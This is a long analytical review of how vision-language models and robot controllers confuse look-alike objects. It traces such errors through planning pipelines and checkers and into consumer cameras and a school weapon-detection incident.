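S = p × q  and  D = (1 − p) × q

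If a clumsy robot chooses the correct object half the time and completes 10% of the tasks it starts, it will complete a wrong task in 5% of attempts. A better robot that chooses correctly 80% of the time and completes 70% of the tasks it starts will complete a wrong task in 14% of attempts. The better robot makes fewer than half as many wrong choices, but nearly three times as many are visible because it completes more of the tasks it starts.

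MESA's one-armed tests included diffusion policy, a small controller trained from scratch without a VLM. A buyer who compared only wrong-task rates would choose it over π0.5, even though it hardly ever completed the right task. On familiar tasks, diffusion policy completed the right task in 1.6% of attempts and a wrong one in about 7%, while π0.5 completed the right task in 62.8% and a wrong one in about 9%. The gap in wrong tasks was much wider with unfamiliar objects, at about 5% for diffusion policy and 33% for π0.5.

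The language following rate avoids this problem because q cancels out, leaving L = p. On familiar one-armed tasks, it was 18.9% for diffusion policy and 87.6% for π0.5.

But q cancels out only if the robot handles right and wrong objects equally well. In the test with unfamiliar objects, the target is new to the robot, but the scene also contains objects from its training. If the robot reaches for the ginger and can't grip it, the attempt counts as neither right nor wrong, but if it reaches for a lemon, it will probably succeed, and the attempt counts as wrong. The language following rate then understates how often the robot chose correctly. If π0.5 handled unfamiliar objects only half as well as familiar ones, its 28.7% would correspond to a correct choice in about 45% of attempts, which is still well below GPT-6.1 Sol's rate.

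Guru and colleagues counted contact instead of completed tasks, which also catches errors where the robot touches the wrong object but fails to finish the task. Zhang, Yang and colleagues similarly scored the first object that the hand reached. By that measure, the video-based controller Fast-WAM and π0.5 both went to the right object first in 47% of attempts when look-alikes were nearby. Fast-WAM never completed a grip, so a count of completed wrong tasks would have shown no errors for it.

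When developers improve a robot's grasping, failed attempts can turn into wrong deliveries, even if recognition hasn't changed. In a kitchen this might be an improvement, since a person can see the mistake and correct it. It would be worse in a pharmacy, where dropping a box causes a delay but delivering a similar one may cause harm.

### Which wrong object the robot picks up

To find out whether the robot chose wrong objects because they looked like the right ones, Wilcox and colleagues recorded which object it picked up each time it completed a wrong task in the one-armed tests. They arranged the counts in confusion matrices.

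π0.5's errors were concentrated in a few pairs. It often picked up an apple when the instruction named a peach or a tomato. Diffusion policy's errors were spread much more evenly over the matrix, as they would be if it were picking up objects almost at random. This is the best evidence in these trials that resemblance misleads a capable VLA, because a robot that ignored appearance would have no reason to favour round, reddish fruit.

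Diffusion policy also often picked up an apple when it should have picked up a tomato, so some of the confusion between the two may reflect how often they appeared in the same scene. This weakens the evidence a little. The published matrices also leave out objects not involved in the 15 most frequent confusions.

On familiar tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 86% to 96% of attempts at each of the four tasks with a tomato, so the tomato error can't have been very common there. "Often" here means often compared with its other mistakes. There is no confusion matrix for GPT-6.1 Sol, which took only the two-armed tests, so it is unclear whether the wrong tasks it performed involved look-alikes, unrelated objects or the right object in the wrong place.

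### Wrong grasps without wrong recognition

A robot can also pick up the wrong object after locating the right one. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the target and another object in simulated tasks that vision-language-action models had learned, leaving the instruction unchanged. In 200 attempts, π0.5's gripper closed on the moved target only 42 times. It usually closed where the target had been during training, and because another object now stood there, an observer would probably conclude that π0.5 had mistaken one object for the other.

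The team measured the model's attention from the words for the target to each part of the image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of this attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30%. The model therefore linked the words to the new position, even though the arm usually went to the old one.

The instruction can influence π0.5's movements directly or through the image tokens. The team blocked each route in turn. By a stricter count, the unaltered model reached the moved target 29 times in 200. It never reached the target when the route through the image tokens was blocked, but reached it 64 times when the direct route was blocked. When the target was in its usual place, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the robot reached the target 199 times in 200.

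This is strong evidence that π0.5 used the target's new position, but that a learned link between the object's name and a place usually outweighed it. Strengthening the influence of the new position and suppressing the learned link, without further training, raised the share of attempts that reached the moved target from 22.0% to 52.6%.

The same link can't explain much of the confusion in MESA, because objects there start at random positions across the table. It is also unlikely to have caused π0.5's errors beside the mango and the tomato, because those tests used objects and arrangements absent from its robot training. It is a serious possible cause of errors wherever a robot works in the same room every day and someone rearranges the shelf.

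A robot can also start with the right object and lose track of it. *World Action Agent* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the VLM Gemini 3.7 Flash directs a simulated arm step by step. In one episode, the instruction was to fetch a patterned bowl on a cabinet. By the 22nd step, the system was directing the arm towards a different bowl, on the stove. By the 41st, it was trying to pick up a ramekin, a small baking dish.

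The system locates objects by searching the latest image for a phrase. Once it had lost the patterned bowl, other objects may have fitted the phrase well enough to be mistaken for it. A test with single pictures could not reveal this kind of failure, because the model might identify the right bowl in the first image and still pursue the wrong one later.

The episode is one of three failures that the researchers examined from a set of 200 attempts, so it is not evidence of how common the problem is. Overall, the system succeeded in 75.6% of attempts on a standard set of altered tasks, compared with 12.8% for π0.5.

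### When the name fits several objects

The instruction "pick up the can" is ambiguous when there are three cans. *Towards Fine-Grained Object Manipulation* (Meng, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem with real robot arms that had to put a drink can in a box, push a carton into a shelf or place a lid on a cup. Each controller trained on 120 demonstrations per task with one particular can, carton or lid. It then attempted each task ten times with that object alone, ten times with two unrelated objects beside it, and ten times with two similar objects of the same kind beside it.

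Three existing controllers each succeeded in at least 66% of attempts across the three tasks combined when the target was alone. Their success rates fell to between 13% and 50% when similar objects were placed beside it. Diffusion Policy and ACT, which had no mechanism for selecting an object, also did much worse with unrelated objects on the table. S²-Diffusion, which received outlines of every object of the right kind, coped with unrelated objects but not with similar ones.

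These low scores are weak evidence of poor recognition. The controllers' input didn't identify which can to take, and a random choice among three would be right a third of the time. The controllers could have learned the can's appearance from the demonstrations, but evidently didn't learn it well enough.

The researchers' own method first identifies the exact object with SAM3, a model that outlines whatever a short phrase describes. For each object, the team takes up to 60 photographs with a phone and pastes them into artificial scenes with other objects. Training leaves SAM3 unchanged and adjusts only the internal numbers for the phrase, until SAM3 outlines that object and not the others. This takes about 15 minutes per object. As in the same-or-different training on household products, the photographs show differences that words may not capture. The controller then receives the position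 and visual features of the selected objects, but not the rest of the picture.

A version based on Diffusion Policy succeeded in 85 of 90 attempts across the three conditions, and one based on ACT succeeded in 79. The Diffusion Policy version made no mistakes with cans, including in the ten attempts with similar cans beside the target. It failed five times in total, so it succeeded in at least 25 of the 30 attempts with similar objects.

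The team also asked the controllers for objects they had never handled, and placed the original training object beside each one as a look-alike. The two versions succeeded in 28 and 23 of 30 attempts. This is a harder test of selection, because a controller would fail every time if it had only learned to reach for the original can.

A separate test with 1,000 pictures of 30 objects shows how much a description leaves out even when it gives an object's colour, brand, type and material. The table gives SAM3's results, in percent, with these descriptions and with the learned versions.

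| Pictures | Input | Target found when present | Target wrongly reported when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Description | 71.9 | 19.0 |
| Ordinary | Learned from photographs | 94.9 | 6.9 |
| More crowded | Description | 59.1 | 14.4 |
| More crowded | Learned from photographs | 85.3 | 7.5 |

SAM3 was designed for short phrases such as "red can", so a chat model might make better use of the full description. The learned versions had also been given photographs of the test objects.

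Lee, Mo and Han (2025), in *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, used photographs to solve a similar problem for existing VLAs. Given about five pictures of a person's cup, their software looks for it among other cups, tints it in the camera image and changes "my cup" in the instruction to, for example, "the red cup". Without the tint and the matching words, the VLAs chose among similar objects more or less at random. A VLA that can pick up any cup may therefore lack the information to identify a particular person's cup, even if its vision is good enough to tell the cups apart.

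Photographs help only when the distinguishing part is visible. Meng and colleagues report that their method can't identify the brand or flavour of a can from above, because the label is on the side. Two different drinks may then look identical, and the robot needs another view to choose between them.

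## Failure analyses: how a wrong name becomes a wrong decision

A robot that mistakes one can for another may deliver the wrong drink, stop with an error, or fetch the right can under the wrong name. The outcome depends heavily on the software that receives the name and on whether anything checks the result.

### Names in a formal plan

Some robots use a vision-language model (VLM) only to describe the scene and leave the planning to a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current situation to a goal. *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (Siburian, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind, ViLaIn-TAMP, for a two-armed robot that prepares food. Its VLM writes out the objects, the current state and the goal in PDDL, a standard formal language for planning problems.

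The VLM draws a labelled box around each object in the camera image, and the labels become the object list. It works out the current state from the image, the boxes and the labels. But the goal comes from the person's instruction, without the image, so the plan can succeed only if the name in the instruction matches a label the VLM gave to something in the image.

Suppose someone asks the robot to slice the apple. The table follows some invented labelling errors through this design.

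| On the table | The VLM's labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An apple | "Tomato" | No plan, because the list contains no apple |
| An apple and a tomato | "Tomato" for both | No plan, for the same reason |
| An apple and a tomato | The two names swapped | A valid plan to slice the tomato |
| An apple and a tomato | "Apple" for both | A valid plan to slice one of them, possibly the tomato |

A missing plan is inconvenient, but it shows that something is wrong. In the last two rows, the plan is formally correct, so the mistake becomes visible only on the chopping board.

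ViLaIn-TAMP also checks, before anything moves, that the arms can carry out each action without colliding. If the plan passes, the robot can probably reach whatever is in the box labelled "apple", but the check adds no evidence that it is an apple.

When planning fails, the VLM receives a description of the failure, revises the problem and tries again. Siburian and colleagues list misdetected objects among the errors this revision should address, and report that it raised mean success by 32.9%. The gain also includes repairs to plans with colliding arms and unreachable objects, so it doesn't show how often the VLM corrected a name. Revision also starts only when planning fails, so it would not start in the case of the swapped labels.

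### Mistakes that do no harm

The VLM might also fix the error in the first row of the table by changing the goal from "apple" to "tomato". With only one fruit present, the robot would then slice the right object under the wrong name.

A wrong name is harmless if something else determines which object the robot uses. Suppose a robot's software has only an apple, a cucumber and a knife on its list of known objects. If the VLM calls the apple a tomato, a step that picks the most similar known name will probably still return the apple. But if someone adds a tomato to the list, the same step will return the tomato. A short list of names hides recognition errors, just as easy answer options do in a picture test, and they can reappear as the list grows.

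A second look can also make up for a faulty description. In *Dive into the Scene*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a separate program list the objects in an image and their relative positions. The VLM uses this list to decide where to zoom in, then checks what is there. When the team deleted 10% to 50% of the objects from the lists for 500 scenes, the VLM recovered about 97% of the deleted objects.

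These objects were missing from the list rather than misnamed. A wrong name may be harder to correct than a missing object, because a closer view of an apple labelled "tomato" still shows something round and red.

### How errors add up

A plan usually depends on many facts about the scene, and a classical planner treats them all as certain. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learns which facts matter for its skills. A large general-purpose model compares pictures from successful and failed attempts and proposes a statement that distinguishes them, such as "the robot is holding the teapot", which must be true before the robot can pour from the teapot into a mug. The model then labels the statement true or false for each new picture, and the planner uses the label to determine which skills the robot can apply.

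One wrong answer can spoil the plan. If the model wrongly reports that the robot is holding the teapot, the plan may go straight to pouring. If it wrongly reports an empty gripper, the planner may add a useless step or find no plan at all.

Suppose a plan depends on 13 such facts and the model reads each correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, then

P(all 13 correct) = 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51

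A model that gets each fact right 95% of the time would describe the scene without a mistake only about half the time. With 99% accuracy per fact, it would do so 88% of the time.

Errors on look-alikes are rarely independent. In Kisel and colleagues' test on the weasel family, nearly all of GPT-4o's mistakes involved polecats. A robot's errors would cluster in the same way. If the VLM mistakes a toy van for a toy car, it will probably get every fact that mentions the van wrong.

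With the same average of 95%, the chance of getting all 13 facts right can be anything from 35% to 95%. The lower limit, 1 − 13 × 0.05, applies if no two errors ever occur together, and the upper limit if all 13 facts are always right or wrong together. For a case in between, suppose three facts concern the van and are either all right (82% of the time) or all wrong, while the other ten are independent and 99% reliable. The average per fact is still about 95%, but

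P(all 13 correct) = 0.82 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

So clustering can make a perfect description more likely than the simple calculation suggests, but clustered errors are much harder to remove. If errors were independent from one reading to the next, the robot could read each fact three times and take the majority answer. This would raise the accuracy per fact from 95% to 99.3%, and the chance of a perfect description from 51% to about 91%. But if the VLM calls the van a car every time, the majority answer will still be wrong.

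SkillWrapper guards against misreadings by scoring each proposed statement against all the recorded attempts and discarding small groups of unusual results as noise. Yang and colleagues say that this reduces the impact of occasional errors, which is plausible. But a regular misreading of one object could produce a large, consistent group of results, which the filter would keep. A different view of the van, or a planner that kept both names as possibilities, would probably help more than another reading of the same picture.

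### What a checker catches

If the wrong name gets into the plan, a separate check may still catch it. Guardian (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) is an 8-billion-parameter VLM trained to check robots' work. Before the robot starts, Guardian receives the instruction, the proposed plan and a picture of the scene, and judges whether the plan is correct. After each step, it judges whether the step succeeded by comparing pictures from before and after. The table shows how often it caught different kinds of error in four test sets, two of them from the same sources as its training data.

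| Error in the plan | Caught (%) | Error in carrying out a step | Caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory steps | 100 | No progress | 96 |
| Wrong placement or state | 90 | Imprecise grasp or push | 89 |
| Wrong order | 88 | Gripper not closed | 86 |
| Missing step | 86 | Wrong object | 85 |
| Wrong object | 63 | Wrong placement or state | 61 |

Guardian also rejected 8% of the correct plans and 9% of the successful steps.

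Wrong objects were the hardest errors to find in a plan. A contradiction can be found from the text alone, but a plan that names the wrong object can still make sense as text. A language model made most of the wrong-object plans by replacing one object with another in a correct plan and leaving the other steps unchanged. To detect the change, Guardian has to identify from the picture which object the instruction means, which is the same problem the original planner had to solve.

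The share of wrong objects that would get past both checks could be anywhere up to 37%, which is the share the plan check misses. The execution check misses 15%, so if the misses were independent, only about 6% (0.37 × 0.15) would get past both, but that estimate is almost certainly too low. The execution check tests whether the robot completed the step in the plan. If the plan is to pick up the tomato and the robot does so, the step has succeeded, even though the person wanted the apple. Guardian also receives the overall task, so it might still detect the error. But its 85% detection rate comes from cases where the robot's action didn't match the step, and the study has no separate figure for robots that correctly followed a wrong plan.

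Most of Guardian's own wrong judgements also start with an error in describing the images. A person read Guardian's written reasoning for 100 cases from each of three real-world test sets and looked for the first error in each wrong judgement. That error was in the image description in 75%, 68% and 93% of the wrong judgements, and in the reasoning in the rest. Guardian's accuracy implies fewer than 20 wrong judgements per 100 cases, so these percentages are rough. They also include errors other than wrong names, such as misstating whether a pot is above or below a burner.

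Even an imperfect checker can be useful. Guardian raised a robot's average success rate from 45% to 54% on ten simulated tasks. Pacaud and colleagues also ran trials on a real arm in which a person moved objects or replaced one with the wrong object while the robot worked. The table gives successes in 60 attempts.

| Checker | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
| Same base VLM, without training on failures | 28 | 25 |
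| Guardian | 44 | 38 |

Part of the gain comes from retries, because the robot could try again up to three times when a checker reported a failure. But the untrained VLM allowed retries too, and Guardian did considerably better. In the undisturbed trials, the robot did worse with the untrained VLM than with no checker. With 60 attempts this may be chance, but a checker can do harm by rejecting successful attempts, and in the clutter trials one VLM judge missed most of the successes.

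### Success with the wrong name

All of this assumes that naming an object correctly matters, which Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected data to test in *VLAN*. They gave VLMs pictures of a route with an obstacle on it, such as a traffic cone or an overhanging branch, and asked for the movements that would take a drone or a four-legged robot to its destination. They recorded whether each model named the type of obstacle correctly and whether its movements succeeded, then published the share of routes with each combination.

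For Llama 3.2, the name was right and the movement succeeded on 4.5% of routes, and the name was right but the movement failed on 16.7%. Its success rate with the right name was therefore

4.5 / (4.5 + 16.7) ≈ 21%

With the wrong name, it succeeded on 20.1% of routes and failed on 58.7%, so its success rate when it had the wrong name was about 26%. The table gives the same calculation for all seven models, in percent.

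| Model | Obstacle named correctly | Success with right name | Success with wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 21 | 21 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 28 | 17 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30 | 57 | 57 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 45 | 64 | 61 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 39 | 68 | 61 |
| Idefics3 8B | 25 | 59 | 54 |
| Molmo2 8B | 15 | 33 | 28 |

Llama did five points better when it named the obstacle incorrectly, but this could easily be chance. It named only about 400 of the 1,931 obstacles correctly, so the margin of error is about as large as the difference. The other models' success rates were up to seven points higher when they named the obstacle correctly. If InternVL had done as well on every route as it did on those where it named the obstacle correctly, its overall score would have risen only from 64% to 68%.

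Hu and colleagues point out that most failures by Qwen2.5-VL 3B and Molmo2 coincided with a wrong name. This is very weak evidence that the two are linked, because these models seldom got either the name or the movement right. Molmo2 misnamed 85.5% of the obstacles and failed on 71.1% of the routes. If the two errors were independent, they would coincide on 0.855 × 0.711, or 60.8%, of routes, which is close to the published 61.4%.

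Recognition may matter more to robots in general than these results suggest. The four-way table appears to leave out the four-legged robot, because its success rates match those for the drone. The drone flies above pedestrian height, and on 71% of the routes the obstacle was too low to affect it. The prompt also gave the obstacle's position and the side on which to pass it, so a model could steer the drone around a branch without recognising it.

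The drone's failures also had little to do with misnaming objects. For every model, most failed flights avoided the obstacle but ended in the wrong place. Llama's flights averaged only 59% of the correct route's length, and identifying a traffic cone more accurately would not have made them longer.

The measure of naming is also uncertain. The table implies that the models named between 15% and 45% of obstacles correctly, but elsewhere the study reports a 61% to 75% match for instructions written for pedestrians. A more informative test would use only the 560 routes where the obstacle was in the drone's way, and would leave the obstacle's position out of the prompt. The published averages imply that InternVL succeeded on about 43% of these routes, compared with 73% of the others, but the study doesn't break down the results for this group by name.

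A model can also make the wrong decision about an obstacle when the picture is clear enough. Hu and colleagues asked models whether the same route was passable for different users. On 38% of routes, Idefics3 gave the right answer for a humanoid robot and the wrong one for a blind pedestrian. Qwen3-VL did so on 2%. The pictures were identical, so the difference must come from how the models applied the user's needs.

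### Seeing the target and failing to reach it

*HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traced failures through a longer task. Nine VLMs each controlled a simulated human body in 41 houses. The VLM chose one short movement at a time, such as a step or a turn, and other software carried it out without letting the body fall. In 1,218 episodes, the VLM had to find a bed, couch, toilet, chair, television or potted plant and walk up to it. In 597 of them, it also had to sit on the target. The best model, Gemini 3.1, completed 16.8% of the sitting episodes.

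Fixed rules assigned each failure to one cause. The table shows the results for all nine models together.

| Stage | Failures due to perception | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target | 23% | Poor exploration (38%) |
| Walking up to it | 9% | Misjudging the body's own state, such as not noticing arrival (34%) |
| Sitting down | None | Sitting where there was no seat (58%) |

"Perception" in the first row means that the target appeared in the picture but the model never mentioned it. This check comes before those for other causes, so an episode with both an overlooked target and poor exploration counts as a perception failure. The 23% is therefore unlikely to understate such errors.

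Siyao and colleagues conclude that recognising the target is not the bottleneck. Their conclusion is convincing for the best model but less so for some others. When the target came into view, Gemini 3.1 failed to report it in about 7% of episodes and Claude 4.8 in about 41%. Some of these targets were tiny, since a target counted as "in view" at 100 pixels in a 512 × 512 image, which is less than the 784 pixels covered by a single patch in a Claude model.

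The targets were also easy to identify, because any bed in the house would do and no objects in the task were designed to look like beds. A model that can tell a bed from a television may still confuse two similar medicine boxes. The study shows that robots can fail often for reasons other than recognition, but not how often they would fail if recognition were hard.

Narrow questions about the current picture were valuable. Before certain movements, a second prompt asked, for example, whether the path was clear or whether the body had arrived. In 100 episodes with Gemma 4 31B, removing these checks cut the success rate for walking up to the target from 27% to 2%, but the success rate for finding it fell only from 58% to 51%.

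### Small targets among similar objects

Xiao and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion and describe perception as a bottleneck for robots that use VLMs. Recognition is harder in their navigation test, which is an existing test they changed so that the targets were smaller, more often partly hidden and easier to confuse with similar objects. They counted perceptual errors in both versions. The results for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, in percent, were as follows.

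| | Original test | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the target | 41.7 | 60.0 |
| Missed some object that was present | 46.6 | 47.8 |
| Reported an object that was absent | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Gave an object the wrong attribute, such as colour | 40.1 | 42.6 |
| Average navigation success | 31.2 | 30.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the target less often, in 22.6% of cases in the original test. Inventing objects, as LLaVA did with blacked-out pictures, was far less common in both models than overlooking them.

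The last row is surprising because Qwen2.5-VL missed 18 points more of the targets, yet its average success barely changed. The two versions used different scenes, and those in the harder version may have been easier to walk through. A robot also gets many views of a room, so it can miss the target in one picture and still succeed. The error rates alone are therefore poor evidence that perception limits success.

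An experiment that altered the image gives better evidence. After the VLM had zoomed in and identified the relevant objects, the software darkened and blurred everything else. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, on the harder navigation test.

| Model | Original picture | Text list of objects added | Irrelevant areas darkened and blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30.7 | 31.2 | 38.2 |
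| GPT-4o mini | 39.2 | 40.7 | 50.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.3 | 62.2 | 67.0 |

The text list hardly helped, which suggests that the models lacked more than the objects' names. However, the list came from an imperfect program, and its length may have distracted the models. The altered picture raised scores by 6 to 11 points, so part of the problem was probably picking out the relevant objects from the rest. Zooming also gave the VLM extra steps to work on the task, which may explain some of the gain, but extra reasoning without the altered picture raised Gemini's score by only two points.

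Gemini still failed in a third of the episodes with the altered picture, so perception was clearly only one of the limits on its success.

These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because recognition has to do different things in each task. VLAN supplies the obstacle's position, and HumanCLAW accepts any bed. Xiao and colleagues ask for one small object among others that resemble it, which is closer to picking out a toy car next to a toy van. Researchers could measure the effect of wrong names directly by rerunning failed attempts with the correct name and location supplied and counting how many then succeed, but none of these studies did so.

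## Reports from products in use

Many home security cameras now identify what passes in front of them and send an alert to the owner's phone. Journalists have collected a number of cases in which the camera was wrong and the owner hurried out of a meeting, watched a clip or ignored the next alert. These cases are good evidence that such errors happen outside the laboratory and of how people respond, but very poor evidence of how often they happen, because people don't contact newspapers about correct alerts.

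The number of errors that reach the public is a product of four quantities:

published errors = descriptions × error rate × share noticed × share reported

Outsiders can see news stories about a product's mistakes, but not its error rate. Suppose a million cameras each describe 20 events a day. If 99% of the descriptions are right, 200,000 are wrong every day, and if 80% are right, 4 million are wrong. Either number is far more than newspapers could report, so outsiders can't tell from the stories which accuracy is closer to the truth.

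The share of errors that owners notice also depends on the kind of error. An owner alerted to a bear in the garden will probably watch the clip, but one told that somebody was raking leaves probably won't, even if the person was using a leaf blower. Published cases therefore overrepresent alarming and absurd mistakes and underrepresent small confusions between similar things. They also underrepresent missed objects, which give the owner no alert to check.

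### Raccoons in Australia

Google's Gemini for Home service uses Gemini models to describe recordings from Nest cameras. Android Authority's *Gemini’s camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* (May 2026) is based on one Reddit user's complaints that the service kept labelling cats as raccoons and sometimes labelled kangaroos and wallabies as people. The user lives in Australia, where there are no wild raccoons, and had turned on personalisation and given Australia as the location.

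The location should have prevented the raccoon error. Even if a dim picture of a cat fits "raccoon" 50 times as well as "cat", Bayes' rule still favours "cat" wherever cats outnumber raccoons by more than 50 to one, and in an Australian garden the ratio is far higher. Gemini most likely either didn't have the location when it described the clip or gave it too little weight.

The kangaroo error is harder to explain. Gemini named kangaroos correctly at other times and sometimes called a wallaby a kangaroo, so its vocabulary evidently included the word. Android Authority suspects that the training data included too little from outside the United States. That is plausible, but distance, darkness or an awkward angle could also make the results inconsistent, and one user's account isn't enough to determine the cause.

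The same user objected that Gemini called utes "trucks". A ute is an open-bed vehicle such as a pickup, so an American would consider "truck" correct. Anyone tallying Gemini's errors would have to decide whether to count this.

### What reviewers found

A reviewer for 9to5Google used the service for about two weeks in late 2025. Gemini correctly gave the make and model of both family cars but was inconsistent about whether one of them was blue or grey. It also called a disc golf cart a bicycle, and partway through a session with a leaf blower it began calling the tool a rake. Gemini may have recognised the cars but not the cart because the web has many photographs of cars captioned with the model name and few of disc golf carts.

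The reviewer found most of the mistakes minor but pointed to a worse one reported by The Verge, in which Gemini called a homeowner's shotgun a "garden tool". It also left a knife out of its summary. Gemini may have confused look-alikes, since a long, thin object in someone's hand could pass for a rake. Google may also have designed it to avoid naming weapons, and we can't tell which from the descriptions alone. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, the descriptions can mention the sound of gunshots, so Google doesn't seem to avoid the subject altogether.

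A wrong description can also make a recording hard to find. Owners can search their video history by typing what they are looking for, which Google presents as a way to avoid opening every clip. A search for a gun might miss a clip labelled "garden tool", and the owner would have no particular reason to open it.

The reviewer in SlashGear's *Can Gemini Make Google Home Less Awful?* called Gemini's error rate low but gave no count. One Halloween alert correctly reported a person in a grim reaper costume, so Gemini had recognised both the character and that someone was dressed as it.

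### What owners did next

Scott Calvert interviewed people who own cameras from other brands, Wyze and Amazon's Ring and Blink, for a Wall Street Journal story in May 2026. The Hindustan Times carried the story as *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?* The last two rows of the table are about the same owner.

| Camera | What was in view | What the alert reported | What the owner did |
|---|---|---|---|
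| Wyze | A neighbour's brake lights in the dark | The neighbour's house on fire | Hurried into a hallway at work, then watched the video |
| Ring | A fat raccoon | A dark-coloured bear | Worried that it was a person, and later declined to pay for AI alerts |
| Blink | Her niece's reflection in a glass door | Someone at the door | Feared a break-in |
| Blink | The owner, sweeping in brown clothes | A brown bear | Took little notice |

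Size should have helped distinguish a bear from a raccoon, because a bear is many times larger and a fixed camera films the same paving and furniture every day, which provide a scale. The system that wrote the Ring camera's description evidently didn't use size well. A model makes the same mistake when it labels a toy car behind a cereal box as a real car.

After the first alert, the Blink owner reasonably stayed calm about the second, but an alert about a real bear would have looked the same. False alarms also make correct alerts less useful, because people stop acting on alerts of both kinds.

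The Blink camera also reported a person jumping from a roof when the owner had only stood up quickly on her screened porch. She suggested that the screen might have caused the error. She could be right, since fine covers like mesh impaired recognition the most in picture tests, but nobody tested the camera without the screen.

The companies replied in general terms. A Wyze co-founder told Calvert that its descriptions were usually accurate and were improving with users' feedback. A Ring spokesman accepted that Ring's descriptions might occasionally be imprecise. Wyze has more than 13 million users, and Amazon has more than 100 million active Ring and Blink devices, but the spokesman didn't disclose how many customers use the AI features, so even a complete list of complaints would not give an error rate.

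### Corrections and extra clues

In Ars Technica's *Unexpectedly, a deer briefly entered the family room* (2025), Gemini also reported deer inside the house of a reviewer who had dogs. After the reviewer told it that the animals were dogs, it reported wildlife less often but didn't stop, and it sometimes described a deer that was "probably" a dog. Telling a model which animals live in a house helps it judge which ones are likely to be there, but doesn't make the picture clearer, so some errors are likely to remain.

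Google has made several changes to help Google Home identify pets. A spokesperson quoted in *Gemini in Google Home Keeps Mistaking My Dog for a Cat*, a 2025 Wired article, said that the company was investing heavily in accurate identification and incorporating users' corrections into the descriptions. Google's release notes, *What's new in Google Home* (2026), list a December 2025 update to better distinguish cats from dogs at a distance. In June 2026, Google added Pet Memory, which lets owners tell the system their pets' names and types.

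Google's Pet Memory should help most when a household has one dog and no deer. If it has two cats, both names are plausible before the camera sees anything, and only details such as coat or size can tell the cats apart. The Verge tried the feature, and it didn't reliably distinguish the reviewer's cats, according to AInauten's short summary, *Google’s Pet Memory forgot who my cats are*. The evidence is thin because the summary includes no counts, but the result is what one would expect.

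In mid-2026, Google added clothing as a clue for its face recognition to use when a face isn't visible. The company expects this to reduce misidentifications, according to its announcement, which is reproduced in GoogleWatchBlog's *Smart Home* (2026). Clothing is useful evidence when everyone in a family dresses differently, but if two brothers share a jacket, the camera may misidentify them with high confidence.

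None of these announcements included an accuracy figure. Google lets users rate each description thumbs up or down, but the share of thumbs down would not be an error rate, because people tend to vote when they notice something unusual. A company could get a much better estimate by choosing recordings at random and having people check the descriptions. With 1,000 recordings, it could measure an accuracy of around 90% to within about two percentage points. It would also need to sample video that produced no alert, to find out what the cameras missed.

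### Alerts that act without the owner

In all of the owners' cases above, a person could watch the video before doing anything serious. Since May 2026, Nest camera owners have been able to describe an event that will start other devices in the house without anyone checking the video first. One of Google's examples is a raccoon near the bin, and Android Authority suggests having that event switch on floodlights. With the same rule, the Australian user's floodlights would come on when the camera mistook a cat for a raccoon.

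Turning on floodlights by mistake does little harm, but an owner can use any event that Gemini might recognise to trigger any routine. Google advises people to describe only things the camera can see clearly. This is sensible for partly hidden objects, but it doesn't help with look-alikes, since the cats may have been in plain view.

### A snack bag in Baltimore County

The best-documented look-alike error with serious consequences happened outside Kenwood High School in Maryland on the evening of 20 October 2025, when 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends. Omnilert, a product the school district uses to search pictures from about 7,000 cameras for guns, flagged the bag in his hand as a possible weapon. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that several police officers later pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him; they found the empty bag.

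In their public accounts of the case, neither the district nor the company said whether Omnilert uses a VLM or a conventional detector, a program trained to find particular kinds of object. The district described software that looks for the characteristics of a firearm, which fits a conventional detector better. The case is therefore not evidence of how accurately VLMs recognise guns. It shows that an organisation can act on a wrong identification even after people have corrected it, which could happen with either kind of system.

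Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) contains this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Safety officials review the picture and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

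The human reviewers took about two minutes to reach the right answer. Under the district's rules, only they decide whether to involve the police, and principals receive alerts and cancellations for information. But Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School* reports that a district spokesperson acknowledged the principal was at first unaware of the cancellation. The principal could also reach the police through the school's officer, without anyone checking the picture again.

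The report also became more definite as it was passed on. The original alert was for an object that might be a gun, and the reviewers rejected it, but the first officer was told that a person had a weapon. By then Allen had put the bag in his pocket, so the officers couldn't see what it was.

A system of this size needs human review. If each camera produced only one false alarm in 10,000 days, the district's 7,000 cameras would still produce about 126 in a 180-day school year. Real guns in schools are rare, so most alerts would probably be false even with a detector this good. The false-alarm rate used here is invented because the district's account included no count of alerts or cancellations.

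Omnilert expressed regret and blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it. The company declined to release the picture, citing its privacy policy. Allen, who said police had shown him the picture, told The Baltimore Banner that it looked like a bag of chips. The reviewers' quick cancellation supports his account, though they may have seen more than one frame.

The company and the district both said the technology had worked as intended. That claim is defensible if the technology's purpose is to send doubtful pictures to a person. It is much less convincing when applied to the whole process, which sent armed police to a student 17 minutes after officials had dismissed the alert.

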